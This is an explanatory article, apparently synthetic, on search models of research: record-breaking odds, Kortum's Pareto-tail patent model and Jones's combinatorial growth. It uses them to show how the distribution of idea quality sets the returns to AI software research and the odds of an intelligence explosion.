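# Research as a Search for Better Ideas: How the Distribution of Idea Quality Sets the Returns to AI Research

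## What does it mean to treat research as drawing ideas from a distribution?

Long-run economic growth depends on new ideas, such as better seeds or better machines. One family of growth models treats the research that produces these ideas as a search. Researchers test ideas whose quality nobody knows in advance, and people use only the best one found so far. The pace of progress in these models depends on how many ideas researchers try and on how quality varies across the ideas they could try.

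Forecasters of AI progress borrow their equations from this literature. AI developers improve their systems partly by adding computing power and partly through software research, which covers training methods, model designs and data as well as code. The usual measure of progress in that research is software efficiency, or how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Forecasters want to know how quickly such gains become harder to find, especially if AI systems take over the research.

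### Keeping the best draw

A draw is one idea that someone tries out. The research stock, K, is the number of draws so far, and the frontier, Z, is the quality of the best of them. A draw that beats the frontier is a record, and its quality becomes the new frontier. Every other draw leaves the frontier unchanged. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) compares research to filling a cookbook. The number of possible recipes is astronomically large, and cooks care only about the best one they have tested. He also cites the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most possible combinations are bad ones, like chicken ice cream.

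The frontier depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the probability that a draw exceeds some high quality x. Suppose quality follows a uniform distribution, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The tail at x is then 1 − x, so a draw has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9 and a 1% chance of exceeding 0.99. The best of K draws has an average quality of K/(K + 1).

| Draws so far (K) | Average frontier | Chance that draw K is a record | Average number of records so far |
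|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1 in 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 in 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 |

Ten draws take the frontier most of the way to the ceiling. The next ninety add about 0.08, and the nine hundred after that add less than 0.01. Part of this slowdown comes from the ceiling, which is specific to the uniform distribution and leaves less and less room for improvement. Records also become rarer as draws accumulate, which happens under every distribution, with or without a ceiling.

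### Why records become rarer

Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* proves that the Kth independent draw from a distribution has a 1/K chance of being the best so far, whatever the distribution's shape, provided there are no exact ties. The proof uses only ranks. Among ten draws, for example, the tenth is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being the best and setting a record. Researchers can therefore search an unchanging pool of ideas with undiminished skill and still wait longer and longer for each improvement.

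Adding up these chances gives the average number of records in K draws: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/K. Godrèche and Luck (2019), in *Records for the moving average of a time series*, give the standard approximation, the natural logarithm of K plus 0.577. The total grows very slowly, from an average of 7.49 records in a thousand draws to 14.39 in a million. Glick reports that even mathematicians and statisticians guess far too high a number. He checked the rule against monthly rainfall in Vancouver over 65 years, counting record highs and record lows and reading each series both forwards and backwards. The series averaged 4.77 records, against a predicted 4.76. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since individual series had between two and ten records.

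Glick cites a comparison from the 1950s in which records were broken far more often in British track and field than in annual rainfall at Oxford. Athletics did not follow the 1/K rule because training and recruitment had improved, so later performances came from a better distribution than earlier ones. The rule also requires independent draws. Godrèche and Luck studied series in which each value is the sum of two successive draws, so neighbouring values share a draw. When the tail of the distribution falls more slowly than any exponential, the chance of a record approaches 1.5/K. Research ideas also build on one another, so 1/K is only a benchmark for research.

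The figure of 1/K is also an average over possible histories. Researchers who find a superb idea early have a lower chance of improving on it than those who have been unlucky. Jones proves that, for any continuous distribution, when K is large, the chance of beating the actual frontier is 1/K multiplied by a random number whose average is one. The frontier Z therefore rises just fast enough that K times this chance fluctuates around one.

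Doublings are the natural unit for measuring growth in the research stock, because the odds of improvement are nearly the same going from ten draws to twenty as from one million to two million. The best of 2K draws is equally likely to be in the first half or the second, so doubling the stock gives an even chance of finding a better idea. On average, it produces about 0.7 records, which are draws better than all earlier ones.

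### A model from sugarcane breeding

Evenson and Kislev brought this picture into the economics of research in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). They took inspiration from George Stigler's 1961 work on the economics of information, and the idea came to them while studying the history of sugarcane varieties. A breeder crosses canes and grows the seedlings, each of which is a draw from a distribution, then picks the best and multiplies it from cuttings.

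In Evenson and Kislev's model, a research team runs a number of trials in each period, and farmers switch to the best result if it beats the yield now in use. Their main example uses an exponential distribution, in which the expected best of n trials is a minimum yield plus a constant times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The same sum gives the expected number of records in n trials. The second trial adds half as much as the first, and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much. Evenson and Kislev (2005) later summarised this relation in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* as a yield that rises roughly with the logarithm of n. A trial costs the same however good the current variety is, but its expected benefit shrinks as yields rise. Eventually the expected benefit of another trial falls below its cost, and technology stops improving unless basic research shifts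 the distribution or opens a new one.

Their evidence came from the breeding station in Barbados, where returns fell within each pool of canes and recovered when breeders moved to a new one. The first programme, which ran from 1880 to 1939, used canes from random crossings. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928, and by the 1930s its breeders were testing about 13,000 seedlings for every success. In 1929 the station began a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for particular traits. Its first five successes took about 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine took about 2,700 each.

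These figures illustrate the model better than they test it. The new programme's first five successes took about 9,000 seedlings in total, and the next nine took about 24,000. If a success had to be a record, meaning better than every earlier cane, the 1/K rule would predict only one or two among those 24,000. Breeders presumably used an easier test and counted a variety as a success when growers somewhere wanted it.

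Later growth theorists extended the idea from one crop to a whole economy. One of them, Kortum (1994), names the 1976 search model as his starting point in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*.

### The standard growth equation

Most forecasts skip the individual draws and relate research effort to progress directly. They use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. With Z for the frontier and E for research effort at a given moment, it reads:

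growth rate of Z = constant × E^λ × Z^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much is lost when many people do research at the same time. Economists call this loss the stepping-on-toes effect (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. If we treat research as drawing ideas from a distribution, two teams that test the same idea in the same month have made one draw between them, and such duplication pushes λ below 1.

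The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the frontier rises, an effect economists call "fishing out." If β is 1, doubling the frontier halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

The two exponents combine into a single returns parameter, r = λ/β. When the frontier doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, and effort must double β/λ times to restore it. So along a path of steady growth, the frontier doubles r times for each doubling of effort. When effort grows exponentially, the research stock grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times the frontier doubles when the research stock doubles.

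"Constant returns", in the sense that matters for forecasts, means that r stays the same as research proceeds. Returns still diminish, but at a steady rate. If r = 1 and the stock is one thousand draws, the next doubling of the frontier takes a thousand more draws, the one after that two thousand, and the next four thousand, so each doubling takes as many draws as all earlier research combined. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes even more draws, because the stock has to quadruple each time.

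### Why it matters whether r is above 1

While humans do the research, r determines how fast the workforce must grow to keep progress steady. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, and those researchers improve the software again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) weighs this feedback loop against the tendency of researchers to find the easiest improvements first, and r determines which effect is stronger. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort equals computing power times software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides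 the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, meaning r is above 1, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two outcomes lie. Let λ be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take a year. With β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the equation packs infinitely many doublings into less than three and a half years. With β at 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last: one year, two years, four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite result to come true, since some limit that the equation leaves out would bind first. (Readers who turn to his paper should know that his r stands for 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β, but the two numbers otherwise differ.)

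In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a similar condition for an economy with several research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. The single-sector model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Epoch AI points out that this model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does little to reduce the computing power experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

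This arithmetic treats λ and β as fixed by convention. Cunningham and colleagues do not, noting that an acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not do so forever. There are separate reasons to doubt that each exponent is fixed. Epoch AI questions a fixed λ in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the standard models, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are, but research divides into only so many tasks that people can usefully do in parallel.

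Whether β can be treated as constant depends on the distribution of ideas. In the uniform example, a constant fits badly. Going from ten draws to twenty raises the average frontier by about 5%, which makes r roughly 0.07. Going from one thousand to two thousand raises it by only about 0.05%, which makes r about 0.0007. Each doubling produces about 0.7 new records on average, but the later records improve the frontier by much less.

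The size of a record also depends on the scale of measurement. Replacing software efficiency with its logarithm leaves every rank unchanged, so the number and timing of records stay the same, but r changes. Erdil and colleagues caution that it may be unclear whether a given series, its logarithm or its exponential is the right measure of the frontier. The choice is easier for the feedback loop, because what feeds back is the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply.

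On that scale, r is constant only if every doubling of the research stock raises the frontier by the same proportion. Which distributions of ideas would produce that pattern?

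## Why did Kortum's model of steady growth need a Pareto tail?

A Pareto distribution produces that pattern. The chance that a draw's quality exceeds x is x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. If a is 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A smaller a means a fatter tail, so outstanding ideas are less rare. The economist Samuel Kortum arrived at this distribution in the 1990s while trying to explain why American inventors were not obtaining more patents.

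### More researchers, no more patents

Kortum compared three US series from 1957 to 1989. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in industry grew by 3.6% a year, so it more than tripled. Total factor productivity, which is the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 2.0% a year in manufacturing and 1.3% across private business, without speeding up. The number of patents granted to American inventors fluctuated around a constant level. In the published version of the work, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) reported that research employment grew sixfold over four decades. The rate at which residents of France, Germany and Britain obtained patents in their own countries also showed no trend between 1952 and 1990. Japan was the only country he studied with a noticeable rise.

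Growth models of the time could not fit these facts. In most of them, the number of inventions was proportional to the number of researchers, so tripling the researchers should have tripled both inventions and growth. Measuring knowledge by the stock of past patents, as some economists did, implied too little growth. A thousand patents a year add 10% to a stock of ten thousand but only 1% to a stock of a hundred thousand. With a flat flow of patents, productivity growth should therefore have slowed continuously, but the data showed no such slowdown.

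Kortum had concluded in earlier work that part of the explanation must be that firms were patenting a smaller share of their inventions. In his search model, however, he assumed that this share was constant, citing surveys of research managers that showed no sign of a decline.

### A patent for every record

The economy in Kortum's model produces a large, fixed number of goods, each with its own frontier. Researchers cannot choose which good to work on, so each idea applies to a random good. The idea's quality is drawn from a distribution that never changes. An idea that sets a record for its good earns a patent.

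The 1/K rule then applies to each good separately. Suppose there are 1,000 goods and researchers have already made 100 draws for each. If they make 4,000 more draws this year, each has about a 1% chance of being a record, producing about 40 patents. Once there have been 200 draws per good, a new draw has only a 0.5% chance. If the number of researchers has also doubled, they make 8,000 draws a year and again get about 40 patents. Which goods improve is a matter of luck, but the luck averages out over so many goods. As long as research grows at a constant rate, the flow of patents stays flat and the number per researcher falls. This is true for any continuous distribution, because the 1/K rule is.

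In Kortum's model, people keep paying for research even as the number of draws needed per patent rises from 100 to 200, because patents become more valuable as the population grows. A patent's owner can charge a premium that depends on how far the new technique beats the old one, and keeps that premium until someone patents a better technique. A larger population buys more of the good, so the owner earns more from the premium. In equilibrium, the value of the average patent rises as fast as the cost of finding one, and a constant share of people work in research. If the population and its stock of skills stopped growing, research and productivity growth would eventually stop.

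### Why the tail has to be Pareto

Steady productivity growth also depends on how large each improvement is. Suppose every patent added 10 units of quality. That would be a 10% improvement for a good of quality 100 but only 1% for a good of quality 1,000, so a constant flow of patents would bring slower and slower growth. For a constant flow of patents to produce steady growth, the average patent must improve on the technique it replaces by a constant percentage, however advanced that technique is.

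Kortum turned this condition into an equation. Let S(x) be the tail, and choose units so that the worst possible idea has quality 1. If the frontier is at x, a new record beats it by a factor of more than y with probability S(xy)/S(x). This probability has to be the same at every frontier, including a frontier of 1, where it equals S(y). Therefore:

S(xy) = S(x) × S(y)

The chance of exceeding 6, for example, must equal the chance of exceeding 2 times the chance of exceeding 3. Kortum proved that only a power function has this property for all x and y, which makes S(x) = x^(−a), the Pareto tail. If a = 2, the three chances are 1/36, 1/4 and 1/9. Only the upper tail has to take this form, because the frontier soon rises above the lower qualities.

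Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, explains the condition by comparing incomes with heights. If we draw people at random and track the tallest so far, the next record holder becomes less likely to be more than 5% taller as the record rises, since nobody is ten feet tall. But if we track the highest income, someone who beats a record of $240,000 is as likely to beat it by more than 5% as someone who beats a record of $2.4 million. Jones cites US data in which this holds for incomes from $100,000 to $30 million. Steady growth in Kortum's model requires the same of ideas, so that a new best idea is as likely to be more than 5% better than the last one however good the last one was.

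Kortum inferred the Pareto tail from growth, without observing the quality of ideas. He showed that the tail must be Pareto if growth is steady, the number of draws grows exponentially and the distribution stays fixed. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones finds it slightly uncomfortable to assume a Pareto distribution, because economists usually derive such distributions from something else. For example, they explain the Pareto distribution of city sizes as a result of exponential growth.

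### From the tail to the returns parameter

A Pareto tail gives a simple formula for the frontier. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the frontier Z is about 1/K. Under a Pareto tail that chance is also Z^(−a). Setting the two equal gives Z^a ≈ K, or:

Z ≈ K^(1/a)

The formula leaves out a random factor for researchers' luck. On average, the frontier's growth rate is the research stock's growth rate divided by a.

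Counting patents gives the same result. Each good gains records at a rate equal to the growth rate of its research stock, and each record raises the logarithm of quality by 1/a on average. If the stock grows by 4% a year and a is 2, the average good gains 0.04 records a year, each record adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of quality, and the frontier grows by 2% a year.

Every doubling of K multiplies Z by 2^(1/a), whether it is the first doubling or the fiftieth, so returns are constant. The standard growth equation follows directly. If research effort E produces E^λ distinct draws in each period, K grows at the rate E^λ/K, and Z grows at that rate divided by a. Replacing K with Z^a gives:

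growth rate of Z = (1/a) × E^λ × Z^(−a)

The exponent β is therefore the tail exponent a. If parallel research wastes nothing, λ is 1 and the returns parameter r is 1/a. If some research is duplication, K counts only the distinct draws. These grow λ times as fast as effort on a steady path, so the frontier doubles λ/a times for each doubling of effort. In general, r = λ/a. (In Kortum's papers, λ is the symbol for 1/a.)

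| Tail exponent (a) | Returns parameter (r) if λ = 1 | Increase in K that doubles the frontier | Median improvement from a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times | 300% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7% |

The last column uses a formula from Jones's 2004 paper, in which half of all records beat the old frontier by a factor of at least 2^(1/a).

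Since λ is at most 1, r can exceed 1 only if a is below 1. A Pareto distribution with a tail this fat has no finite mean, so the average quality of the draws keeps rising as researchers make more draws. Kortum assumed that a is above 1, which rules out this case.

His data imply very different values of a, depending on how much productivity growth research causes. If research caused all of it, dividing productivity growth by the 3.6% growth in researchers gives an r of about 0.55 for manufacturing and 0.36 for private business, so a is about 1.8 or 2.8, respectively. The median record would then improve a product by 47% or 28%, which seems a lot for a typical patent. Estimates of r from statistical studies of research and productivity are generally 0.1 or less, which makes a at least 10. At those values, industrial research explains only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

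Kortum compared both possibilities with the share of US pay that went to research, about 3.3%. With a at 2.8, the model predicted at least four times that share, even if people discounted the future at 11% a year. With a at 10 and the same discount rate, its prediction was close to the actual share. He offered imitation as another, more speculative reason why firms do less research than the model predicts. The model implies that 3.6% of the patents from a given year lose their value each year, as better ideas replace them, but in Germany, owners of patents at least five years old were giving up more than 10% of them a year. But if the smaller estimates of r are right, crediting research with all productivity growth makes the tail look much fatter than it is.

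### If the number of researchers stops growing

In this model, the frontier grows exponentially only if the number of draws does. A constant number of researchers adds the same number of draws every year, so the research stock grows by 2% a year after 50 years, 1% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200 years. If a = 2, the frontier grows half as fast, and its growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

Kortum thought that no fixed distribution in his framework would let a constant number of researchers sustain exponential growth. Jones later found a distribution outside that framework that would, with a tail so fat that the logarithm of quality follows a Pareto distribution, but he does not consider it realistic. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of teaching notes on Kortum's model, gets sustained growth from a constant number of researchers by assuming that the whole distribution improves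 as the frontier advances.

### What happened to patents after 1985

The number of patents stayed flat only until around the time Kortum was writing. According to Jones, American inventors obtained roughly 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they obtained 186,000, and foreign inventors brought the total to 390,000. Jones prefers the total because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Kortum had left out foreign patents because they mostly result from research in other countries, but the American count alone has more than quadrupled. *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) describes a plateau since 2021 and reports about 325,800 new utility patents in 2025, a count that excludes design patents.

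Testing the Pareto assumption requires data on both patents and productivity, because steady growth in research produces a flat patent count under any continuous distribution. In the model, productivity growth equals the number of records per good multiplied by the average size of a record, and a Pareto tail keeps that size constant. Jones calculates that the rise in total patents should therefore have made US growth eight times as fast, which did not happen. If the number of patents measures the number of records and the number of goods is fixed, the average record has become a much smaller percentage improvement.

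Defenders of a constant flow can reply that patent counts are not comparable over time. In 1982 Congress set up a specialised appeals court for patent cases, which many saw as friendly to patent holders, and other reforms followed. If patents became easier to win or more worth having, the flow of valuable ideas might still be constant.

Jones tests this reply with a measure of breakthrough patents from Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021). *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* uses the text of patents to identify the most important ones, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Inventors would presumably have patented such ideas under both the old rules and the new. The annual number of breakthroughs rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, and more than twentyfold over the whole century. It collapsed during the Second World War, changed little from 1950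 to 1980 and rose roughly eightfold between 1980 and 2002. Computers and electronics account for much of the recent increase, but even without them breakthroughs grew by 2.0% a year after 1950.

Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, concluded that the new court did not explain the surge and credited changes in how firms manage research. A summary by the NBER, the research bureau that released the study, gives their reasons. A friendlier court should have made the United States more attractive to inventors everywhere. But foreign inventors showed no special preference for US patents, while American inventors were applying for more patents both at home and abroad. The increase was also spread across many technologies, and small firms and new applicants shared in it.

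But if better management produced more good ideas, Kortum's model would again predict faster productivity growth. Kortum and Lerner also describe a shift towards applied research, which yields more patentable discoveries. That shift would again support a version of the original reply, since a patent would then represent a different kind of result.

More recent evidence challenges the claim that patents per unit of research have been falling. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to census records of American firms. Among firms in the official research surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–81 level by 2012–16. Among publicly listed firms, the ratio ended lower than it began. Kortum's model requires the ratio to fall while research is growing, so the broader data contradict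 it for this period. But the data begin in 1977, so they don't cover the earlier decades that gave rise to his puzzle.

Fort and colleagues also find that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity did not weaken, which they take as evidence that patents have not declined in quality. But their estimates relate percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents to percentage growth in its sales per worker. That relationship can stay the same even if each new patent adds less, because one more patent is a smaller percentage of a larger stock. The finding therefore leaves open whether the typical record has shrunk.

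Kortum fixed the number of products in his model to keep the mathematics simple. If that number grew instead, total patents could rise while each product still improved at a steady rate, and the model could keep its Pareto tail. Jones instead takes the patent record as support for a model with a thinner tail, in which the typical new idea is only slightly better than the last and researchers work through possible combinations at an explosive pace, but patent totals alone are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

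## How does the shape of the tail set the returns to further research?

Jones argues for a thinner tail using a theorem about the best of many draws. The theorem links the frontier to the research stock under any continuous distribution, so Jones can compare Kortum's Pareto tail directly with the alternatives.

The theorem is about the product K × S(Z), where K is the research stock and S(Z) is the chance that the next draw beats the frontier. Jones proves that once K is large, this product follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one, whatever the distribution of ideas.

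### Where the frontier sits after K draws

The proof takes a few lines. The best of K draws is no higher than x only if all K draws are, which happens with probability (1 − S(x))^K. Pick any positive number m, and let x be the quality that a draw exceeds with probability m/K. The product K × S(Z) is at least m exactly when the frontier is no higher than x. Therefore:

probability that K × S(Z) ≥ m = (1 − m/K)^K

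As K grows, the right-hand side approaches e^(−m), which describes an exponential distribution with an average of one. When K is 1,000 and m is 1, it is 0.3677, close to the limit of 0.3679.

The formula no longer depends on the shape of the tail, and Jones explains why in his slides on the paper. We can give each draw a score equal to the chance that another draw would beat it. One draw in a hundred lands in the top 1% and scores below 0.01, one in ten scores below 0.1, and so on, so the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution. The frontier has the lowest score, and the lowest of K such scores averages 1/(K + 1).

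Luck still matters. Nine times in ten, K × S(Z) lies between about 0.05 and 3. After a million draws, the next one therefore has a chance of beating the frontier somewhere between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 330,000. To describe a typical path, set the product to one:

S(Z) = 1/K

After K draws, the frontier is the quality that one draw in K exceeds. After 1,000 draws, it is the threshold for the top 0.1% of ideas, and after a million, the threshold for the top 0.0001%. The shape of the tail determines how far apart those two thresholds are.

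### A rule for any tail

Suppose that raising a quality threshold by 1% makes a draw 5% less likely to exceed it. Economists would say that the tail has an elasticity of 5 at that point. To keep K × S(Z) near one, the research stock must grow by 5% for each 1% gain in the frontier, so r is 1/5. The same reasoning works for any elasticity:

r = 1 / (elasticity of the tail at the frontier)

The elasticity at x is −d ln S(x) / d ln x. As with the Pareto tail, duplicated research multiplies the returns to effort by λ.

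This r applies only to the next small increase in research at the current frontier. It stays constant only if the elasticity is the same at every quality the frontier reaches. The tail must then be a straight line on a graph of ln S(x) against ln x, and a line with slope −a is the Pareto tail. Kortum reached the same conclusion by asking how large the average patent must be. A tail that is close to Pareto over the range the frontier crosses gives a nearly constant r over that range.

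The same elasticity appears in the theory of pricing. Lariviere (2006), in *A Note on Probability Distributions with Increasing Generalized Failure Rates*, considers a firm whose customers each have a private limit on what they will pay. The share of customers willing to pay more than a price p is the tail S(p), so the elasticity of the tail is the elasticity of demand. He shows that this elasticity is constant for a Pareto distribution and rises for many others, including the lognormal. He also proves that if the elasticity never falls, the distribution has a finite average exactly when the elasticity eventually exceeds 1. For research, if r never rises and average idea quality is finite, then r must end up below 1, however high it starts.

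### From a thousand draws to a million

The table applies the rule to six distributions as the research stock grows from 1,000 draws to 1,000,000, or about ten doublings. The uniform distribution runs from 0 to 1. The normal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential has an average of 1. In the lognormal, the logarithm of quality follows the normal above. The Pareto has a tail exponent of 2. In the log-Pareto, the logarithm of quality follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.

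| Distribution | Frontier at K = 1,000 | Frontier at K = 1,000,000 | r at K = 1,000 | r at K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Normal | 3.09 | 4.75 | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| Exponential | 6.91 | 13.8 | 0.145 | 0.072 |
| Lognormal | 22.0 | 116 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 31.6 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-Pareto | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 3.3 | 33 |

Under the uniform distribution, the frontier has almost reached its ceiling, and r is 1/(K − 1). Increasing research a thousandfold divides r by about a thousand.

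The exponential distribution has no ceiling. Its tail is e^(−x), which has an elasticity of x, so r is 1/Z, or 1/ln K. Each doubling of the research stock adds about 0.69 to the frontier, so the percentage gain shrinks as the frontier rises. Doubling the frontier from 7 to 14 takes about ten doublings of research. The normal distribution has an even thinner tail. Its elasticity rises roughly with the square of quality, so r falls roughly as 1/Z².

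The lognormal is the hardest to tell apart from a Pareto. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of quality, and quality is measured as a multiple of the median idea's, then r is roughly σ²/ln Z. With σ at 1, this is 9% too high at a thousand draws and 4% too high at a million. Because ln Z rises slowly, r falls slowly. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 lowers it only from 0.297 to 0.281. Over a few doublings of the number of draws, r would look like a constant with some noise.

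Changing σ multiplies every value of r by the same factor. With σ at 4, r is 1.19 after a thousand draws and 0.81 after a million. This spread is extreme, since the best of a thousand ideas is over 200,000 times as good as the median one. But it shows how a tail with a finite average can keep r above 1 for many draws before r falls below 1, as Lariviere's result requires.

Under the log-Pareto, r is a third of ln Z, so it rises without limit. If the exponent is 1 instead of 3, the logarithm of the frontier is proportional to K, so a fixed number of draws each year sustains exponential growth. Kortum missed this case because he used standard extreme value theory, which only shifts and rescales the best draw, whereas here one has to take its logarithm. Jones finds such a tail unrealistic because it implies far more inequality among firms than economists observe.

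Anyone who measured r at a thousand draws and assumed it was constant would mispredict the returns to further research under most of these distributions. Under the exponential, they would expect a thousandfold increase in research to raise the frontier by a factor of 2.7, but it only doubles. Under the lognormal, they would expect a factor of 7.8, but the actual factor is 5.3.

These figures describe a typical path, and actual paths vary more by luck when the tail is fat. After a million draws, 90% of the time the frontier lies between 12.7 and 16.8 under the exponential distribution, and between about 580 and 4,400 under the Pareto. The history of one field therefore gives a noisy estimate of r when the tail is fat.

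The frontiers in the table are exact quantiles. Jones's table of distributions leaves out constants. This doesn't affect most of the long-run growth rates he wants, but it matters for the lognormal, where a constant belongs inside an exponent. He writes the frontier's growth as exp(√(ln K)), but the leading term is exp(√(2 ln K)). At a million draws, these two expressions equal 41 and 192. The exact frontier is 116, so even the corrected expression is only a rough guide at that size.

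### The same ideas on a different scale

Several rows of the table describe the same ideas on different scales. For example, the normal frontier of 3.09 is the logarithm of the lognormal frontier of 22.0, yet r is 0.096 on the normal scale and 0.30 on the lognormal scale.

Taking logarithms also turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one. If software efficiency has the tail x^(−a), the chance that its logarithm exceeds t is e^(−at). When a is 2, the frontier rises from 31.6 to 1,000 while its logarithm rises from 3.45 to 6.91. As a result, r stays at 0.5 on the efficiency scale but falls from 0.145 to 0.072 on the logarithmic scale, as in the exponential row. In general, taking logarithms divides r by ln Z.

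Other changes of scale have less effect. Changing units, such as from hours to minutes, doesn't change r because it multiplies every quality by the same number. Squaring every quality doubles r, but constant returns stay constant. Moving the zero point also changes r. If the normal distribution in the table had an average of 10 instead of 0, r at a thousand draws would be 0.023 instead of 0.096.

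Every continuous distribution of idea quality has a scale on which returns are constant. If each idea is rated by 1/S(x), so that a one-in-a-thousand idea rates 1,000, the frontier after K draws is about K and r is always 1. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure that should eventually grow exponentially when research inputs do. If research consists of draws, and the number of draws is proportional to inputs, this means choosing the scale on which the tail is Pareto. The standard growth equation then fits, but constant returns are partly a result of the choice of scale. They are a claim about the world only when something else fixes the scale, as the supply of research labour does when AI systems work on improving AI.

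AI progress can be linear on one measure of capability and exponential on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. The leading models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 points a year. The score also predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. A gain of 0.55 points therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

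Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score rose from 1.60 to 2.65, or 66%. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, the time horizon grew about 48-fold. Measured over that interval against the same research stock, r would be nearly eight times as large for time horizons as for scores. The 66% is also arbitrary, because Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of one benchmark. If the zero were one point lower, the increase would be 40%. Both measures also reflect growth in computing power, so neither isolates the frontier of software research.

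Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement. If so, evidence that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down partly reflects the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them.

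A model of the feedback loop has to use the same scale on both sides of the equation. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that in most models of the loop, AI systems become more numerous, while most people imagine them becoming smarter. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective computing power, so using it as the measure of output would lower r. But a smarter researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise r again. Ho and Whitfill find little data on how much research a given gain in intelligence would add. Until someone measures this, a lower r on an intelligence scale is no reason to expect a weaker loop.

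### Steady growth from a thin tail

So far, the number of draws has grown exponentially, so steady growth has required a Pareto tail. Jones was uneasy about assuming that tail, so he used a thin tail and let the number of draws grow much faster than exponentially.

He builds on work from the 1990s by Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman, who emphasised that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If researchers have N ingredients and each recipe either includes or leaves out each one, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million, so doubling the ingredients from ten to twenty is enough to produce the thousandfold increase in the earlier table.

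In Jones's model, researchers add ingredients and learn the quality of every new recipe they make possible. The number of researchers grows with the population, so N grows exponentially and K = 2^N grows far faster. Jones calls this combinatorial growth. The next table shows the frontier as N doubles twice. It adds the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans and which has an even thinner tail than the normal distribution.

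| Distribution | 10 ingredients (1,024 recipes) | 20 ingredients (1 million) | 40 ingredients (1.1 trillion) | Growth of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.07 | 2.70 | 3.36 | Slows |
| Normal | 3.10 | 4.76 | 7.05 | Becomes steady |
| Exponential | 6.93 | 13.9 | 27.7 | Steady |
| Lognormal | 22.1 | 117 | 1,150 | Accelerates |
| Pareto (a = 2) | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | Accelerates |

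Under the exponential distribution, the frontier is proportional to ln K, which is proportional to the number of ingredients, N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the frontier does too. Under the normal distribution, the frontier rises by 54% with the first doubling of ingredients and 48% with the second. The gain per doubling approaches 41%, which means the frontier eventually grows at half the rate of the ingredients.

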